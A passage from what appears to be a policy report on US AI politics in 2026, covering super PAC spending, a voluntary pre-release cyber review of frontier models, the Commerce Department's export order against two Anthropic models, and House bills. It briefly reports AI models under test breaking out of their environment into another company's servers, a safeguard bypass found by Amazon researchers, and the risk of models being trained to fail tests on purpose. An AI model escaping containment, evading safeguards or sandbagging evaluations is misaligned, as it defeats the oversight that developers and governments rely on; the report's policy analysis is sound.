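| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
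| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Public First did better in these races, but the sample is tiny, and party explains the results better than AI policy does. In the closest races, most of the Republicans either camp supported lost. A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates who lost in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

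Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centers helped shape some key races. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. That opposition may have hurt Graham, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Ohio and Texas, where the big industry spending came from the cryptocurrency industry. Whatever its cause, the change of control sets back Leading the Future's main goal of overriding state laws.

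### The cryptocurrency precedent and the trouble with win rates

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network. In 2024 Fairshake built up a large fund, attacked candidates who favored strict rules and rewarded allies in both parties. It took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, lost his seat, and claimed to have backed the winner in 91 percent of its races.

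Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won. Fairshake still reported success in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had supported candidates who lost.

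A committee can get a high win rate by backing likely winners, without affecting a single result. For example, a committee that supports 80 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 20 who each have an even chance should expect about 88 victories even if its money has no effect. In primaries for 88 seats, AI and cryptocurrency groups together got the result they wanted in 80, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money went to the winning side, according to White's *Election results*.

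Losses can also be a misleading measure of the spending's effect. Close races in the same year tend to swing toward the same party, so in a strong year for Democrats, a dozen Republicans could lose even if AI money had helped each of them a little. A better test would compare each result with a forecast made before the money was spent. Even that test would be hard to apply to AI spending in 2026, because so little of it went to close general election races.

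### What polls show about regulation

Most Americans seem to want more AI regulation, although poll questions are usually too broad to show which rules people want. In a May 2025 survey of likely voters nationwide, more than 70 percent favored a role for both state and federal regulators in AI policy, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach*. In December 2025, Navigator Research found that support for more AI regulation exceeded opposition by 48 percentage points.

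In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area, but opponents mostly cited the environment and quality of life. Someone could oppose a data center for those reasons and have no opinion on whether the government should test AI models before release.

AI also did not seem to be decisive for many voters. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it still ranked only 29th. This helps explain why a super PAC might prefer to advertise on other subjects. It also suggests that AI differs from cryptocurrency, and *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argues that the crypto playbook "doesn't work for AI". An attack that draws attention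 to a candidate's wish to regulate an unpopular technology may win that candidate votes.

### Whether lawmakers changed position

This spending is meant to influence lawmakers as well as election results. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that lawmakers who regulate AI without the industry's input would face expensive attacks, while Public First signaled that it would help them. Bores warned during his campaign that the attacks would deter other legislators, according to Newsday (2026).

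The public record has more examples of lawmakers resisting political pressure over AI than of lawmakers giving in to it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his June race for the state senate. He said he would keep working on AI. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 while Leading the Future was spending millions against Bores.

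Public First's support for politicians is also weak evidence that it persuaded them. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported that the politicians it backed included Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was then running for governor of Tennessee. She had helped defeat the federal moratorium on state AI laws months before the group existed, so the group was rewarding a position she already held.

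By October some in the industry doubted the strategy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may have dismissed it too quickly, because the spending may deter legislators without anyone noticing. A legislator who decides not to introduce a bill for fear of an $8 million attack has no reason to say so. Leading the Future still has enough money for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

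## The June 2026 order on testing models before release

President Trump spent his first year back in office opposing rules on frontier models. In June 2026 he signed an order that sets up a government review of these models before release. The review covers only the danger of cyberattacks, and developers can choose whether to take part.

### The Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and reported that the model had already found thousands of serious ones. Earlier models could also find flaws but often couldn't tell whether an attacker could exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Mythos could tell, and it could combine several previously unknown flaws into one sophisticated attack.

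Such a model can help a software company repair its products or help a criminal break into them. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations so they could fix their own software first. When the company planned to add another 70 organizations, the White House objected, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and everyone else.

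The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, then met with technology companies and trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the office was discussing a requirement for the Pentagon to test AI used by federal, state and local governments. The plan went beyond the work of the center at NIST, which tests models only under voluntary agreements.

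There is good evidence that Mythos caused the change in policy. Before April, the administration had shown little interest in reviewing models. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that concern about models like Mythos led officials to draft the order. OpenAI soon announced a model with similar skills, so the government could not treat the problem as one company's. Officials also wanted to rely less on the companies. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former official said that earlier government tests had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to take a model and test it themselves.

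### The canceled signing

The White House shared a draft order with companies on May 19 and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He also said the order "could have been a blocker", Quartz (2026) reported.

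Accounts of who changed Trump's mind rest mostly on anonymous sources, and several name David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an official who said Sacks called Trump that morning without telling others and "derailed it". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico report that the two men spoke the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system could later become mandatory.

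Politico also named Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as opponents of the draft and OpenAI as a supporter, according to SiliconANGLE. Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all said they couldn't attend, which reportedly also contributed to Trump's decision.

Days before the planned signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to toughen the order by making testing mandatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a group within the administration that wanted Trump to sign the order.

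### How the draft and the order differ

Trump signed the order on June 2. The signed text is almost identical to the draft that Gizmodo obtained from an unnamed source, although news reports described the May version as broader or stricter. The match is strong evidence that the leaked draft was genuine.

| | Leaked May draft | Order signed June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Review period | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
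| Scope | Models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Same |
| Compulsion | Voluntary, with a clause against mandatory licensing | Same |

Besides crediting Sacks with the shorter period, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cited a source who said he kept the program voluntary when others wanted it to be mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. A source also said that he and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause against licensing. But all three features were already in the leaked draft. Sacks may have won them before May 21, or the sources may have exaggerated his influence.

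The shorter period was still a real concession. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models to test at once under a 90-day review, but only about two under a 30-day review. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*).

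The evidence of influence on this order is stronger than for most AI policies. The only substantial change from the first version of the text to the second addressed a complaint about delay that was reportedly made between the two. However, Trump already disliked the draft, and no company is known to have asked for 30 days in a published letter.

Opponents of review also failed to get most of what they wanted. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the core of the program survived. A critic of the order, quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, called it a major win for the administration's safety advocates and a defeat for Sacks.

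### How the review works

Section 3 of the White House's published order creates the review. For example, a company might be developing a model that can break into hospital networks without human help.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and to choose the threshold for including a model in the program. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the program. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn its model's score.

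The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that this label "isn't voluntary at all", because the agency uses a test that the company can neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about released models, which the agency can test for itself, but it would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. A developer that stays out of the program could therefore probably avoid the label until release.

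The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that because the criteria are classified, the public can't comment on them as it usually can when an agency writes a rule. The firm also warned that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency.

**Government access.** If the model qualifies, the company may let officials use it for up to 30 days before any "other trusted partners" receive it. Many reports instead describe this as 30 days before public release, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, in its summary of the order, and Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Public release may come much later than partner access, or never. If the hospital-hacking model went to the government on September 1, selected hospitals and banks could receive it by October 1, and the public might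 wait until the new year. In June, Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to selected organizations, almost two months after announcing it.

Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. A developer could offer a week, which might be too short for a thorough test.

The order calls for safeguards on confidentiality, security and intellectual property while the government has the model. It leaves the terms of those safeguards to the framework, even though a copy on a government network could be another target for thieves. The order also does not require the developer to fix any problems officials find.

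The company and the government then choose which trusted partners get the model early, so that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Trump also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order includes no criteria for choosing partners. A bank with early access could fix its systems while a competitor waited, and Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that officials could use the power to choose partners to favor some companies over others.

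Nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This wording prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing system. It is narrower than the ban on licensing that some reports describe, because officials can still use their powers under other laws, which section 5 preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

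### The August framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework that would put section 3 into practice. On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been finished on time but would not describe its contents or name a starting date (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

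The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it and would show it only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

Reports differ on how widely officials shared it. Forlini's sources said several smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Both could be true if several small companies attended but most did not.

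The most important reported detail is an exemption for open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes it to three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the review would focus on top models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Exempting open-weight models because they have been less capable than the best closed ones is unnecessary, since a capability threshold would already leave out weak models. The exemption matters only for an open-weight model that is good enough at hacking to pass the threshold. A review before release would be most useful for such a model, because nobody can recall it afterward. Exempting Chinese open-weight models makes less difference, because their developers would be unlikely to give the NSA early access anyway.

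### Lobbying over open models and publication

Nvidia had an interest in the exemption because open-weight models create demand for chips well beyond the largest AI companies. Jensen Huang, its chief executive and a prominent supporter of open models, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before the August meeting. Nvidia employees attended that meeting, where participants discussed open models. Axios did not report what Huang or his staff asked for, so it is unclear whether they influenced the policy.

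The administration also had its own reasons to favor open models. On the day officials told developers about the exemption, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to be "the preferential adoption by planet Earth" (Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)). A review that slowed American open models could leave more of the world market to Chinese ones. Nvidia may only have supported a decision that officials already wanted to make.

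In September more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest AI companies, which know the rules, while everyone else has to guess. A group of senators had already asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy within 30 days. In their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they also called for a public framework in law so that companies and their customers could "understand the rules of the road".

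The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government soon released 132 pages but blacked out almost everything except a few officials' names, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director announced the refusal in a letter on October 30. The White House had not published the framework by September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

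### Which models the government has reviewed

The government has not published a list of the models that have gone through the review. Companies and reporters have identified several that officials examined in the summer of 2026, but all of those examinations began before the framework was finished.

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before launching it on June 26. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and gave officials the partners' names. The public got access on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. On July 21, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Officials also worked with Anthropic on the security of the two models that the Commerce Department had restricted.

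It is less clear what has happened since August. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models" and described many conversations with frontier developers. He named no company, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks didn't establish whether the program was fully operating. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that new models were already going through the review by September, but offers this as the group's belief rather than a documented fact.

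The public may also be learning less from the government's older testing program. In June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told NIST's testing center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). A senator wrote to the administration about the reports on June 26 (the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

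### Whether the rules should be secret

The NSA has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If it published the test questions, developers could train models to answer them or to fail them on purpose. Some tasks might also reveal unrepaired flaws that the agency knows about. Publishing the threshold would be less dangerous, but could help developers keep their models' scores just below it.

These reasons do not apply to most of the framework, which covers matters such as who can take part, how long the government keeps a model and how it chooses partners. An official acknowledged to Axios that the framework is not classified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark does not explain why the framework should be withheld. The document could contain companies' trade secrets or details of how agencies protect the models, but officials could remove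 those passages and publish the rest. Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for the classified tests or thresholds.

Secrecy keeps Congress from knowing whether the program works or whether officials are using it fairly. A company that officials did not choose as a trusted partner can't find out why. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. No evidence suggests that officials have done this, but outsiders would have no way to know if they did.

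Safety researchers can't learn from the program either. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed accounts of the incident within about six weeks. But Protect Democracy points out that researchers working on fixes cannot know whether the government's review tests for such behavior.

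Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. His criticism may assume too much, because it isn't clear that the program has a safety standard. The classified threshold determines which models the government wants to examine, but the order doesn't set a second threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release. If the benchmark became public, the developer of the hospital-hacking model could learn whether the government would want to examine the model, but perhaps not how to satisfy officials.

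*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists other unanswered questions, including whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain, whose AI institute has tested American models before release.

### Whether a voluntary review can become compulsory

A review can become compulsory in practice without any change in the law. Ropes & Gray warned that when most companies join a voluntary program, it can become the standard that customers, investors and courts expect. For example, if a hospital sued a developer after an attack, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the developer had skipped a review that all its main competitors accepted. A&O Shearman added that a company that stays out might attract closer attention from national security officials.

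The launch of GPT-5.6 suggests that government pressure can work much faster. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, and Altman called the restricted launch "bad news", but the company accepted it. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress argues that this implicitly threatened every other developer and so made the program voluntary in name only.

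OpenAI never said it feared the same treatment, and it had other reasons to cooperate, including its government business and its plans to sell shares. The delay also lasted only 13 days. But the company said publicly that it disliked the request and complied anyway, so the case is fairly strong evidence that a frontier developer finds such requests hard to refuse. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which did not yet exist.

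The review still differs from a licensing system, in which releasing a model without permission would be illegal. A small developer with no federal contracts might refuse the review and face no penalty. In some ways, though, a company under informal pressure has less protection than a license applicant. A licensing law would normally set criteria and deadlines and let applicants challenge a refusal in court, while a company that agrees to a request has no formal decision to appeal.

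Sacks tried to weaken the voluntary review because he feared it would become a licensing system. The Center for American Progress shares his concern and believes this has already happened, but it wants Congress to write public rules with judicial review.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, thought an order would be better than private deals between officials and companies with no stable rules. Their argument was reasonable in May, but keeping the framework unpublished removes much of that advantage. The best evidence that the program is voluntary would be a developer that declined the review, released a powerful model and suffered no retaliation. As long as the list of participants is secret, outsiders may not be able to tell whether any company has done this.

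## The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first explicit federal limit on the release of a frontier model. The department had no published safety standard to apply, so it used export control law.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organizations for cyberdefense. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials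 had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

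There are conflicting accounts of June 12. The source close to Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An administration official said the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

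### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before sending either model abroad or giving any "foreign person" access to it, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, "foreign person" generally covers anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident, including people in the United States on temporary visas and many of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations but did not order a shutdown.

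Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many requests don't come from a person logging in. A business may have built the model into its sales software or an automated agent, which employees of several nationalities then use. With months to prepare, Anthropic might have found customers who could vouch for all their users, but the order took effect at once.

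The order was therefore poorly suited to the danger. Taken literally, it would have let an American ransomware gang keep using Fable 5 but cut off a Canadian hospital. It worked as a safety recall only because Anthropic could not separate its American users from the rest.

### How export law reaches a hosted model

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One of the department's export rules lets its Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

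The bureau can impose this requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that takes effect without public comment. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

Applying these powers to a hosted model is harder than applying them to a chip, because the model stays on the company's servers. A customer sends in a question and gets back an answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, discusses three things that the government might treat as the export:

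| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (its trained parameters) | Foreign employees who can reach them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| The model's answers | Foreign users who receive controlled information, such as attack code | Lutnick did not say which answers or controlled items he meant |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | The bureau has treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

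Only an export control on remote access would justify an order this broad. Yet the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government's best reply may be that access can amount to a transfer. A foreign developer could ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished version, but the rules don't treat giving the finished version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

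Lutnick's order also applied worldwide, although the military-intelligence regulation names particular countries. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether the order was legal. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the full letter was public, thought the legal authority was plausible but doubted that it covered all remote use. A control on the weights, or on specified kinds of attack code, would be easier to defend.

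Even if the order was lawful, a private letter gives other developers no safety test that they can pass in advance. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish a control that lists the technical features that concern it. Developers would then at least know which models need a license.

### What the evidence showed

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company reviewed Amazon's report and later said that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

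Officials were worried about more than those findings. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger was what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed more completely. That concern is reasonable, since attackers can use a small gap to find a larger one. But Anthropic said no tester had found a way to unlock the model's hacking abilities broadly, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary.

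Distrust of Anthropic probably contributed too. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had expanded the list of organizations with access to an earlier Mythos model, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when officials asked.

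Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee on July 14 that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for that work. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the emergency is hard to explain, unless CAISI reached that view only after June 12.

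### How Anthropic regained access

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. According to press accounts from the time, which Herrera and Nolan cite, the officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such safeguards, and the company eventually regained access with weaker ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main fix as an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

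Blocking 99 percent of attempts is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors for misuse. Whether 99 percent is good enough depends on those other protections. The government has not said what rate it required.

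On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he had considered the risk that the model might be diverted into the wrong hands. He exempted a list of approved organizations and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 lasted until June 30, and the public regained access on July 1.

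The less protected model thus returned first, which makes sense under export law because the government knew who would use it. CAISI tested the safeguards and Lutnick made the decision, but neither published a test that Anthropic had to pass. Kessler said letters like Lutnick's do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and promptly warn it of serious safeguard failures. Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" in his letter, but it is unclear whether he made any of these promises a condition of lifting the controls.

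### What companies asked for

Cybersecurity professionals organized first, asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in an open letter dated June 14 to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk. More than 120 people eventually signed, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the signers included security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe.

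Trade groups that had welcomed Trump's light approach to AI now wanted a written procedure. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process" to replace one-off decisions. He did not ask for a licensing law, and a published voluntary procedure might have satisfied him.

Other industry representatives said they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it restricted their products too, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Public statements may therefore understate how much the companies objected. OpenAI, which had just limited its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases".

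Anthropic asked for the most regulation. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. After the shutdown, the company said it still supported giving the government that power under a transparent process set by statute, and on June 30 it asked for rules that applied equally to all frontier developers.

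Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging safeguard failures. Their proposal scores each failure on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about on June 12, although companies have an interest in setting a high bar for what counts as a serious failure.

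Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, who could restore access and whether future controls would go through public rulemaking. Kessler gave a partial answer in July. Asked whether the administration would publish rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Officials finished a review framework in August, but it has not been published.

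### The case for an emergency power

Tests before release cannot find every problem. Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, yet Amazon found a gap within two days of the launch. If a government could act only before release, it could not respond to a serious flaw that appeared afterward.

The government might also need to act within hours. Writing a regulation usually takes months, and a public explanation could show criminals how to exploit the flaw. A voluntary system doesn't help if the developer thinks officials are wrong, as Anthropic did. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path.

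In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warns against trusting technical fixes because none is permanent. He also warns that excessive controls push customers toward foreign alternatives, as happened with satellites and encryption. The shutdown took away a tool that defenders were using to repair software. An emergency power is therefore easiest to justify when a flaw gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, and Anthropic disputed that this flaw did.

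### The case against power without criteria

Without criteria, a developer cannot tell what would trigger an order or end one. Even cooperating with the government offers little protection. CEPA, a think tank, objected that the government had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before launch, then disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts they needed, leaving an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

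Unwritten criteria also make favoritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during their dispute over military uses. In August a federal judge struck down the label, writing that invoking national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The ruling did not concern the export order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated that order as further proof that the Pentagon was right to expel the company. In September Lutnick said Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*), which sounds more like a judgment about loyalty than about safeguards.

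Some evidence also points against a vendetta. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. OpenAI had much better relations with Trump, yet officials pressed it to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI complied, whereas Anthropic had resisted. Officials most likely had a real security concern and treated Anthropic more harshly because they distrusted it.

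Clear criteria would make that explanation easier to check without necessarily slowing an emergency response. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately, then require them to show the developer their evidence within days, state the conditions for restoring access, and defend the decision before a judge.

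## The House bills on audits and incident reports

Six weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, six members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set written rules for such emergency orders. The bill would also make developers report dangerous incidents and require the larger ones to publish safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. It grew out of a June 2026 draft, and one of its authors announced a further revision in November, the same day three other members outlined a competing bill.

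### The June draft and the July bill

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It included provisions on frontier models, workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The frontier rules would not apply to most companies that only use AI, as the law firm McGuireWoods pointed out in *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

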